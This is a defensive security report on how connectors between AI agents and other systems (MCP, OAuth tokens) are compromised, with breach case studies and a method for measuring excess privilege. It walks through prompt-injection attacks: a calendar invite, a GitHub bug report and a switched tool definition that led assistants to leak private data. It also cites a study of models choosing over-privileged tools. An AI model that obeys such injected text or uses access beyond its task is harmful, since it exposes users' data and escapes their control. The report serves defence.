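# Connector Compromise in AI Agent Integrations: Limiting and Repairing the Damage

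## What connectors are and how they are compromised

A connector is the software and stored permission that let an AI system read from or act on another system, such as a mailbox, a ticket queue or a company database. A language model by itself only produces text, but with a connector it can look up an order, send a reply or close a support ticket. ChatGPT and Claude users know the feature as "connectors" or "connected apps", according to Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP*.

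A connector is compromised when an unauthorised person gains control of it or its permission. The attacker can then do whatever the connector could do, which is often more than its job requires. For example, a program that only drafts replies may have permission to read and delete every message in a mailbox. Organisations can reduce the damage beforehand by restricting what the connector can do. After a compromise, they have to cut off the attacker's access and correct the records the attacker changed.

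### Hosts, clients and servers

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by the protocol's lead maintainers, reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month.

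Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application that a person uses. It keeps the conversation, applies the consent rules and calls the model. For each connector, the host creates a client that communicates with exactly one server. The MCP server is the connector itself, and it can be a process on the user's own machine or a remote service. Servers are not supposed to read the whole conversation or see into one another. But the model reads text from all the connected servers together, so one server's text can affect how the model uses another.

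A server offers its abilities as tools. Each tool has a name, a description and an input format, which together are called its tool definition. The model uses this definition to work out what the tool does and when to call it. The client requests the list of definitions, and the model can choose a tool from it without a person's help, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

MCP is still changing. The July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake and the protocol's own sessions, so each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and enterprise security among the priorities for coming releases. In November, the maintainers moved to two releases a year (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). Anyone relying on a detail of MCP should check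 it against the version their software uses.

### Grants, scopes and tokens

People once connected one application to another by handing over a password. The application had to store the password, received everything the owner could do, and kept that access until the owner changed the password for every application at once. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, list these faults as the reason for OAuth, the standard that most connectors rely on for permission. (Version 2.1 was still a draft in October 2026; MCP builds on an earlier draft of it.)

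Under OAuth, the owner of an account logs in at an authorization server and approves the application's request. The recorded consent, called a grant, covers one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail. OAuth leaves each provider to define its own scopes, so a connector cannot request a narrower permission than the provider offers.

The authorization server then issues tokens, and the application sends an access token with each call. Access tokens are meant to be short-lived. When one expires, the application can use a longer-lived refresh token to get another. It sends refresh tokens only to the authorization server, not to the service that holds the data. In MCP, the access token is normally a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it.

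The authorization server sets how long a refresh token lasts. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a token that stays valid as long as it is used at least once every seven days. A thief could also keep such a token valid by using it, unless the authorization server also requires proof of the application's identity that the thief can't provide.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a support worker asks an AI assistant to add a note to a ticket and mark it resolved. The worker has already logged in to the host, and the browser stores proof of that login, usually a session cookie. The host gives the model the request and the available tool definitions. The model picks a tool for updating tickets and fills in the inputs. The model doesn't need a token to do this. Privacy International lists this separation of credentials from the chatbot as one of MCP's technical merits.

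The client sends the call to the connector with an access token attached, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* requires for every HTTP request once authorization is in use. The client obtained this token after first calling without one. The connector rejected that call and listed the scopes required, the client opened the authorization server's page in the browser, and the worker approved. When the current call arrives, the connector verifies that the token is meant only for this connector.

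The connector needs a different token to reach the ticket system, which the ticket system's own authorization server issues. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the connector from forwarding the token it received from the client. The ticket system validates the connector's token and scopes, changes the ticket and returns a result. The result passes back through the connector and the client to the host, where the model reads it and writes an answer for the worker.

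| Credential | Where it is | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's login session | Worker's browser, and the host's session records | The assistant and every connector the worker may use through it |
| Access and refresh tokens for the connector | MCP client, inside the host | The connector's tools |
| Access and refresh tokens for the ticket system | The connector's storage, and sometimes its memory caches or logs | The ticket system itself, within the granted scopes |

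The tokens in the last row need the most protection, because anyone who holds them can access the ticket system directly, without going through the assistant or the connector.

Many installations are simpler and less secure than this. Authorization is optional in MCP, so some connectors accept calls from anyone who can reach them over the network. A connector that runs on the user's machine and exchanges messages with the client through the operating system takes its credentials from its environment, typically from settings made by the user or an administrator. Other programs on that machine may be able to read these credentials.

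### Who runs the connector

A software vendor can run a connector as a service for its customers. The vendor then stores the tokens for the outside system, perhaps for hundreds of customers in one place, so a single theft can expose them all. The customer has no code to maintain but cannot inspect the token storage or see what happens on the vendor's machines.

An organisation that runs the connector itself keeps the tokens on its own systems. It can restrict the connector's network access and read its logs, but it is also responsible for updating it. Many organisations install connectors from public registries, where anyone may be the author. The organisation then holds the credential, but a stranger controls the next version of the program that uses it. If the organisation writes the connector in-house, it controls both the credential and the code, except for the software libraries its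 developers include.

### Two official documents

Government agencies published two documents on these arrangements in spring 2026. The broader one is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) of the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May. The six agencies advise governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry that they should never give agentic AI broad or unrestricted access and should use it only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, though this guidance is not legally binding.

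In one of its illustrations, an organisation lets an agent sort customer tickets and look up account information, then adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, uses the agent's cached permissions to call account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Because the scenario is invented, it illustrates how such failures combine but is not evidence of how often they happen.

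The other document, NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), covers only MCP. The agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center released version 1.0 of this information sheet on 20 May (NSA, 2026). The agency wrote it as part of its duty to protect national security systems, the Department of War and the defence industry, but the recommendations suit any organisation that uses MCP. NSA judges that adoption has outpaced the protocol's security, with many implementations leaving out authentication entirely and many keeping poor logs or none.

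The sheet cites the November 2025 version of MCP and is now partly out of date. The July 2026 revision has no protocol sessions, so the sheet's warnings about stolen sessions no longer apply to the current version. Its criticism about tokens is still valid, because MCP still makes authorization optional and recommends short-lived access tokens without requiring them.

### Routes to compromise

Some attacks give the attacker the connector's credential, while others only let the attacker direct its use. An attacker who steals a token can use it from any computer, at any speed, and without going through the host's confirmation prompts, until it expires or someone revokes it. An attacker who only directs the connector is limited to the tools it offers, and the host's checks still apply. But replacing the token does not stop this attacker, who can direct the connector's use of the new one in the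 same way.

An attacker can **steal tokens from the vendor**. The tokens may be in a database, a cache or an uncleaned log file. Because they are valid, the attacker's requests look legitimate to the outside system. ASD's ACSC and its partners say theft is easier where organisations leave keys unchanged for long periods or share them among several agents. Attackers used stolen connector tokens in breaches in 2025 and 2026.

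**A poisoned software update** gives the attacker the connector's credential and a foothold wherever the connector runs. The connector's program has to read its tokens to work, so hostile code inside it can copy them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists a malicious payload inside the server among the attacks on locally installed connectors, and warns that such servers run with the same privileges as the client. An attacker may not need to break into the real publisher's systems. NSA describes MCP software that looked up tools by name in public registries and could be made to load an attacker's code under a similar name. The model does not protect against this, because an agent cannot tell a malicious MCP server from a legitimate tool provider (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*).

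**A changed tool definition** lets the attacker use other connectors. MCP allows a server's tool list to change over time, and the model treats each description as guidance on what to do. The NSA sheet describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to the same client as a trusted WhatsApp connector. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The client then exposed WhatsApp messages without notifying the user. The researchers did not need the WhatsApp credential because the client was already connected to a server that had it.

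MCP provides for a notice when the tool list changes, but the server sends it, so a hostile operator can leave it out. The NSA also found that a connector users have already approved can often gain new abilities without further approval.

**A stolen user session** normally lets the attacker use the connector but not obtain its tokens. The attacker takes over the worker's login, perhaps by copying the session cookie, and types requests to the assistant as that worker. One variant does yield tokens. Some connectors use a single fixed identity with an outside service for all their users. After a user first approves access, the service may leave a cookie in the browser that records consent for that identity. The attacker sends the user a link containing the attacker's own return address. When the user opens it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives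 a code to exchange for access tokens to the connector. These tokens let the attacker act as that user on the outside service, but only through the connector. MCP's remedy is for the connector to get the user's consent for each client separately before passing anyone on to the service.

**Hostile text that steers an unaltered connector** at first gives the attacker only use of the connector's access, not possession of credentials. In this attack, called prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions into something the model will read, such as an email or a shared file, and the model follows them. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone without authority tricks into using its own. Privacy International reports that a security researcher used a malicious calendar invitation to make a chatbot disclose emails through its Google connectors. Nobody had altered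 the connectors, and their tokens were valid. Support desks are vulnerable to this attack because strangers write much of what their assistants read. The attacker can also gain possession of a credential by getting the assistant to reveal a ticket into which a customer once pasted a password.

The usual safeguard against borrowed use is to have a person confirm each action. MCP's recommendation is that someone should always be able to refuse a tool call. Privacy International doubts that people will keep checking each action, because they get tired of consent screens and tick the box that allows everything from then on.

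### An example firm and two test cases

An invented firm will show what these attacks cost and what each defence changes. It runs a support assistant on its own network. The assistant makes 20,000 connector calls a day, about 14 a minute around the clock, so no employee could confirm them one by one. It uses three connectors, all of which follow MCP:

- The ticket connector runs on a vendor's systems, and the vendor stores its token. It makes 300 writes a day.
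- The mail connector runs on the firm's own servers. The firm installed it from a public registry.
- The database connector is the firm's own work, and the firm runs it.

The ticket system holds 50,000 tickets, of which 600 are open. Customers or staff have pasted passwords or keys into 200 of the 50,000. An assistant that can read those 200 tickets is not confined to non-sensitive work, so by the six agencies' standard the firm has already given it too much access.

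In case A, a thief steals the ticket token from the vendor's storage and uses it for ten days. An access token that expires within an hour would not last that long, so the thief must have either the refresh token and whatever is needed to redeem it, or an unusually long-lived access token. The thief's requests go from an outside computer to the ticket system without crossing the firm's network. The assistant keeps working throughout, and the real connector makes about 3,000 writes under the same permission. The firm will later have to tell these writes apart from the thief's.

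In case B, an attacker inserts hostile code into an update of the mail connector, and the firm installs the update as usual. The code now runs inside the firm's network and has access to the mail token. It can read and send whatever mail the token allows, and try to connect to the firm's other machines, including the one that runs the database connector.

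## What attackers did with stolen connector tokens in 2025 and 2026

Two real breaches followed the pattern of case A, in which a thief takes a token from a vendor's storage. In August 2025, an attacker used tokens from Salesloft's Drift chat agent to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of organisations. In a breach disclosed in April 2026, an attacker used a token from Context.ai, a small AI company, to get into the hosting company Vercel. In a third incident, in October 2026, a security startup's agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, but the companies have not said whether a connector's token was involved.

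### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft makes software for sales teams, including a chat agent called Drift. Customers can connect Drift to other systems, such as Salesforce, where companies keep records of their customers, sales and support cases. Customers grant Drift access through OAuth, and Drift's systems store the tokens.

The attacker began with Salesloft's account on GitHub, where developers store and build software. In a statement that SecurityWeek quotes, Salesloft said the attacker had access from March through June 2025, downloaded content from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically. The attacker also explored the Salesloft and Drift application environments. The attacker then accessed Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and obtained the tokens for customers' integrations, according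 to the part of the statement that CyberScoop quotes.

Salesloft published these findings in early September without explaining how the attacker had entered the GitHub account. The attacker may have moved from GitHub to AWS using a cloud key left in the source code, but this is a guess.

On 26 August, Google's threat analysts published an advisory about an attacker they track as UNC6395. According to the advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacks on Salesforce accounts began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attacker had stolen refresh tokens as well as access tokens, which would explain how the access lasted at least ten days. The attacker did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens were valid.

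In the queries that Larsen and colleagues reproduce, the attacker first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in an organisation's Salesforce records. One query then fetched the names, email addresses, phone numbers and last login dates of 20 active users, and another fetched up to 10,000 support cases. The attacker exported large volumes of data from many organisations in this way.

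The analysts judge that the attacker mainly wanted to collect credentials. After the export, the attacker searched the copied data for AWS access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Such a search takes little skill, since the identifiers of long-term AWS keys all contain the letters AKIA.

The attacker deleted the query jobs from Salesforce, but the logs remained, so customers could see which queries had run. They could not see what the attacker later found in the copied data, because that search took place outside Salesforce. Google advised customers to run the same search on their own records and replace every key or password they found.

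The same method would work on the invented firm. Five queries of 10,000 records each would copy all 50,000 of its tickets, including the 200 that contain passwords or keys. The thief would need only read access, and those credentials would keep working after the firm revoked the ticket token.

#### The mailboxes and the second revocation

On 20 August, 12 days after the first known attack, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for the Drift application. Salesforce also removed Drift from its marketplace. At the time, Salesloft indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected.

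This was wrong. On 28 August Google's analysts confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts (Google's mail, documents and office software for organisations). The tokens gave access only to accounts connected to Drift, not to other mailboxes in the same organisation. In response, Google revoked the Drift Email tokens and switched off the integration. The tokens seem to have stayed valid for about a week after the first revocation.

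Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. The experience of Elastic, a software company, shows why customers should not rely on the first announcement. Although nobody had notified Elastic that it was affected, it investigated because it used Drift. It found no intrusion into its Salesforce records, but one of its email accounts was exposed through Drift Email.

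#### How many organisations

Google told The Hacker News that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, and its analysts gave CyberScoop the same count (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later report by The Hacker News (2025). Neither count measures how many organisations lost a password or key that still worked.

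### Context.ai and Vercel, spring 2026

Unlike the Drift customers, who had chosen Drift as a supplier, Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai. In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a consumer product in which AI agents helped to write documents and build spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions.

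Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace. Because Context.ai lost the token, it has an interest in pointing to a customer's settings, and Vercel has neither confirmed nor disputed the claim in its bulletin. Either way, one employee's consent was enough to create the token the attacker later used.

In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the consumer product. In April, after Vercel supplied information, Context.ai concluded that the intruder had also "likely" stolen OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users.

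Closing the environment did not disable the copied tokens at Google, and Context.ai has not reported revoking them in March.

Vercel (2026) describes the rest of the attack in a bulletin first published on 19 April. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into a Vercel environment, then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. Vercel judged the attacker highly sophisticated because they moved quickly and knew Vercel's programming interfaces in detail.

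Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. The attacker may have signed in to Vercel with the Google login or read a login link in the employee's email. Either way, the token's reach extended well beyond Google. A token's reach is everything an attacker can access with it, directly or through other credentials found along the way.

#### Why the "sensitive" variables fared differently

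An environment variable is a setting that a program reads when it runs. Developers use these variables to keep secrets out of their source code, so they often contain database passwords, signing keys and keys to other services. On Vercel, customers could mark a variable as sensitive, but many left theirs unmarked.

Vercel encrypted variables not marked sensitive in storage, but its systems could decrypt them, which let developers check their settings. An attacker with enough access could decrypt them too, so the encryption gave no protection. Vercel stores variables marked sensitive in a form that users cannot read back. Arcade, a vendor of tools for AI agents, reports no evidence that the attacker accessed these sensitive variables.

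An attacker who could alter the customer's program could still make it send out a marked secret, because the program must receive the value to use it. Vercel advised customers to check their recent deployments (the versions of a program put into service) for any they did not recognise.

Vercel also warned that deleting a project or an account was not enough, because a copied database password would still work afterward. Customers had to replace their secrets before deleting either. Vercel has since announced stronger default settings for environment variables, which should help customers who didn't think to mark them as sensitive.

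#### When it began

Published dates for the start of the intrusion differ by almost two years. The security company Trend Micro first put it around June 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Context.ai's account, because the Office Suite did not come out until June 2025, so no user could have granted it a token before then. Trend Micro later revised its analysis to say the intrusion began with a malware infection at Context.ai in about February 2026.

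The February date comes from Hudson Rock, a cybercrime intelligence firm, according to NHI Management Group. Hudson Rock found that Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved passwords and login sessions, had infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had sensitive access. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* describes the infection only as a likely point of origin.

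It is a plausible one, since it came about a month before Context.ai found the intruder. But Context.ai does not mention malware in its statement, and it has not publicly described how the attacker first got in, according to The Stack. Vercel gives no starting date. The two companies' bulletins establish an intrusion at Context.ai by March 2026, a token theft before the AWS environment closed, and public disclosure on 19 April. They do not show when the attacker first used the token against Vercel, how long the attacker stayed inside, or when the token stopped working.

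The number of known victims also rose after disclosure. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, then searched its logs more widely and found a small number of additional compromised accounts. It also found a few other accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to this attack and did not appear to have started on its systems. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after announcing it.

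Vercel said the compromise of Context.ai's Google application may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. It published the application's identifier so that administrators could check their own accounts for the application.

### Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026

Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran AI agents against Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. The results became public on 26 October. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Cathedral says the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

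Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems. That part held some business contact details and basic user account records, but the company said Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the vendor confirmed a fix.

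Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the findings were. Cathedral described them as a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger a leading AI developer. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, not fully followed the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum.

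Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's invitation. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem, that applications connected to company systems are a difficult risk for everyone, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view appears in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's story.

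凤凰网 also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12-hour figure cannot cover the whole effort. The companies have not named the vendors or the flaws, so the agents may have used a stored connector token or exploited an unrelated fault in the vendors' software.

Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, links a later wave of break-ins to the theft of AI access tokens, which let a thief run models at someone else's expense. These tokens do not by themselves give access to a company's mail or tickets, so the comparison below excludes these break-ins.

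### The cases compared

Drift takes up two rows here because its Salesforce and mail tokens had different dates.

| Case | Entry point | Credential | Reach | Time to detection | Time to revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, Salesforce | Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's AWS environment | OAuth access and refresh tokens | Customers' Salesforce records, and whatever the keys in them opened | Not published, but at most 12 days after first known use | 12 days after first known use |
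| Drift Email | The same | OAuth tokens for Drift Email | Google mailboxes connected to Drift | 19 days after known use | About 19 days after known use |
| Context.ai and Vercel | Context.ai's AWS environment, possibly after a malware infection | One Vercel employee's Google OAuth token | The employee's Google and Vercel accounts, then customers' readable environment variables | Unknown; Context.ai found the intruder in March 2026 and learned of the token theft in April | Not published |
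| Cathedral and Anthropic | Third-party business software | Not disclosed | Parts of Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems | Not published; monitoring flagged some activity before Cathedral reported it | Access cut off the same day, according to Anthropic |

The times in the table are not directly comparable, so they do not show that Anthropic detected its intruder faster than Salesloft did. The Drift times start at the first known use of the tokens, which must have been stolen earlier. Anthropic's "same day" measures how quickly it responded and excludes the time the agents were inside before the monitoring flagged them.

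The two token thefts suggest that case A's ten days are realistic, and that even the vendor may miss the theft. Context.ai found the intruder in March, and Vercel disclosed its breach 19 to 49 days later, depending on the exact date of the discovery. During that time, Context.ai did not know that its users' tokens had probably been stolen.

The customers had more control over what a stolen token could open. Drift Email tokens gave access only to the connected mailboxes, while the broad access a Vercel employee had granted led to a second company account and then to other companies' secrets. In the Salesforce thefts, the damage beyond Salesforce depended on whether someone had pasted a key into a support case.

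### How common such breaches are

Two confirmed thefts are not enough to estimate how often vendors lose connector tokens, because the rate also depends on how many vendors store them and how many thefts went unnoticed or unannounced. If 1,000 vendors stored connector tokens throughout 2025 and 2026, two thefts would mean an annual rate of 0.1% per vendor. If only one theft in ten became public, the rate would be 1%. With 10,000 vendors and the same underreporting, it would be 0.1% again. The disclosures do not show which of these assumptions is closest.

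A single theft at one vendor affected all 700 or more organisations in the Drift case, so their number is weak evidence of how likely a theft is at another vendor.

The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical. Google's analysts investigated the Drift thefts, and information from Vercel led Context.ai to the stolen tokens. A theft from a small vendor whose customers lack such resources might never be discovered. The detection times have the same bias, because a table of disclosed breaches omits intrusions that nobody has found. Cathedral's test was a single success against one company, reported by a startup that sells security tools, and researchers have less reason to publicise tests that find nothing.

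Some thefts from 2026 may not have surfaced yet. More than four months passed between the attacker's first access to Salesloft's GitHub account and the first known use of the Drift tokens. With a similar delay, a vendor breached in autumn 2026 might not find out until spring 2027.

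## Measuring how far each connector can reach

An organisation can work out what an attacker would gain from a connector before any attack by measuring the connector's reach. Reach is counted in pairs of a resource and an operation, such as reading one particular ticket or sending mail from one particular mailbox. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, count an AI agent's authority in the same pairs. The pairs that the connector doesn't need for its job are its excess reach. Removing them doesn't affect the job and reduces what an attacker could do with the connector.

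### Counting resources and operations

The count takes four steps:

1. List every connector and grant, with its owner, credential, scopes and tools.
2. Write down which operations the job needs, and on which resources.
3. Work out every pair of resource and operation that the credential allows.
4. Subtract the needed pairs from the allowed pairs. The remainder is the excess reach.

The organisation has to look in several places to complete the list. The administration page of an outside system usually shows OAuth grants, including any that employees made on their own, as at Vercel. It may not show connectors that use a fixed key, which are common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on fixed keys or on personal access tokens, which users create by hand, and 8.5% used OAuth. To find the rest, the organisation has to search configuration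 files and scan its network for MCP servers. NSA advises repeating the scan, because servers can change the ports on which they accept connections. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend comparing the register with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key missing from it.

The permissions a connector needs should be determined from its job, not from the scopes it already has. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent a named owner and a written purpose, which is a good place to start. Logs also help, but they show what a connector used, which can differ from what it needed. A permission that nobody has used for months may still be necessary for a yearly export. Parkinson and colleagues also point out that frequent use does not make a permission safe to hold permanently.

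For the third step, a connector's reach depends on the token's scopes and on what the account behind it may do. The tool list doesn't show the full reach, because a thief with the token can bypass the tools. The same scope for reading files can cover two folders on an employee's account and the whole company's files on an administrator's.

The invented firm's ticket connector works only on open tickets, and 600 are open at a time. Its token allows it to read and update all 50,000 tickets. Because tickets open and close every day, the firm should define the access the connector needs as a rule ("read and update open tickets") rather than a list of ticket numbers.

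| Operation | Tickets the token allows | Tickets the job needs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 50,000 | 600 | 49,400 |
| Update | 50,000 | 600 | 49,400 |
| Total pairs | 100,000 | 1,200 | 98,800 |

In case A, the job needs only 1.2% of the pairs, so the thief can read about 83 times as many tickets as the job requires. This gap is not unusual. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed.

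A plain count treats all pairs as equal, although changing a record usually does more harm than reading it. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. If the firm's connector only had to read open tickets, its needed set would weigh 600 and its token's reach would weigh 200,000, about 333 times as much. The weights are arbitrary, so they are more useful for deciding which connector to narrow first than for estimating a loss.

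### Following secrets and other connectors

The thief's access extends beyond the ticket system, and a graph can show how far. Each point in the graph is a credential, a connector or a system. For example, an arrow runs from the ticket token to a customer's database if someone with the token can find the database password in a ticket. The search starts at the compromised point and adds every point its arrows lead to, then repeats from the new points until there are no more to add.

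*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) turns such a graph into a number. Each service v has a weight w(v) for how much its compromise would matter, and the impact of a compromise at point x is the sum of the weights within reach:

impact(x) = Σ w(v), over every service v reachable from x

The expected impact for the whole system is the sum of each point's impact multiplied by the probability that an attacker compromises that point. The credentials most exposed to theft should therefore give access to the least. Few organisations know these probabilities, but even in a rough ranking, a token in a vendor's database would rank as more likely to be stolen than one that never leaves the organisation's own servers.

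In case A, the first round of the search adds the 50,000 tickets. The second adds the 200 passwords and keys inside them, which is what the Drift attacker was looking for in customers' support cases. The third adds whatever those passwords and keys open. The ticket system doesn't show this, so the firm has to find out who issued each one and what it allows.

Some of the 200 secrets will no longer work. *Agent Authenticator* also cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (9%) were valid. At that rate, about 18 of the firm's secrets would still work. Secrets in tickets may age differently, so the firm should treat all 200 as working until it has checked them. A single secret can give access to many repositories. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) traced 119 GitHub credentials exposed on the web to 9,720 code repositories, an average of 82 per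 credential, and 4,270 of those repositories were private.

Nearly all of this exposure comes from excess reach. If the secrets are spread evenly across the tickets, a token limited to the 600 open tickets would have exposed only two or three secrets.

If the ticket token allows updates, a thief can also use it to write instructions into an open ticket. The assistant may follow them when it reads the ticket, using the mail and database connectors. This path belongs in the graph, although it is less certain than a working password because the model might ignore the instructions.

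What an attacker can reach depends on the starting point:

| Where the attacker starts | Direct reach | Further paths |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen ticket token (case A) | Reading and updating 50,000 tickets | Whatever the 200 secrets open; the assistant, through text in an open ticket |
| Hostile update to the mail connector (case B) | Whatever the mail token allows | Secrets in the mail; other machines on the firm's network; the assistant, through the connector's tool definitions and results |
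| Hostile text in a customer's ticket | The tools of all three connectors, if the model follows the text | Secrets in any ticket or message the tools can read |

Connectors can also pass data to companies the organisation never assessed. The security firm PromptArmor reviewed all 487 connectors in Claude's directory and judged that 189 probably pass requests to a second AI service. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* gives the example of a Zoom tool that searches meetings, which may send a query containing sensitive data to one of Zoom's AI suppliers. The data could then be stolen from that supplier too, although this does not let an attacker do anything new at Zoom.

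### Where excess reach comes from

The most direct cause of a connector's wide reach is a broad scope. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this with an assistant connected to GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers posted a bug report to a public repository and included hostile instructions in it. When the user asked the assistant to look at the repository's open reports, it followed the instructions. It fetched data from the user's private repositories, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, and published it where anyone could read it.

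Parkinson and colleagues report that a broad token of GitHub's older type gives an assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and that these tools work in all the repositories open to the user. Summarising one repository's bug reports needs only two read-only tools on that repository.

The NSA blames the leak on the lack of finer permissions. Invariant Labs blames the design of agent systems, since the server's code worked as intended. The hostile text made the assistant misbehave, but the token determined how much the assistant could leak. Parkinson and colleagues note that a token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack. Invariant Labs also recommends limiting access to the necessary repositories, but considers fixed token permissions too rigid for agents whose tasks vary. It sells a product that applies limits while the agent runs.

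GitHub (2025) later added a scan for passwords and keys in tool calls that involve public repositories. The scan blocks one way for an attacker to reach other systems, but it would not have caught a salary.

Scopes also tend to grow. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes for new features and never drop any when a feature ends. Microsoft describes the same pattern in organisations, where a team gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than the new task needs.

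Unneeded permissions can cause harm even without an attacker. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could do the job, three of which had more privilege than it required. Six of the models used an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of the tasks, and connection errors made this more likely. GPT-5.2 chose an over-privileged tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so in 35 others after trying two narrower ones. Newer models may choose better, but removing over-privileged tools works with any model.

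Shared service accounts also extend a connector's reach. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. If several connectors share one, it needs the permissions for all their jobs, and a thief who compromises any of the connectors gets all those permissions. Sharing among users has a similar effect. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes employees who cannot open a repository themselves but can ask an agent with company-wide access to fetch its contents. The inventory should therefore list a shared account's full reach under every connector that uses it.

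#### Who can use the reach

Other faults let more people use the pairs already within a connector's reach without adding new ones. One such fault is checking authorisation only at start-up. In the six agencies' scenario of a compromised scheduling component, the attacker called account functions that should have required a new check for each request.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of 6,137 MCP servers. In 46.4% of them, authorisation was missing, or the server stored or reused an earlier decision without checking who was calling. Servers that checked once and saved the result made up only about 3% to 10% of each category, and many more had no check at all. The 46.4% figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers' program missed 8% to 10% of the authorisation checks in a test sample.

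Even if a connector checks every request, outsiders can use it by tricking a trusted agent into acting for them, a problem known as the confused deputy. ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate this with a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then sends the agent requests that lead it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out every action. The inventory should therefore record who can supply text that the assistant reads. At the invented firm, that includes anyone who can open a ticket.

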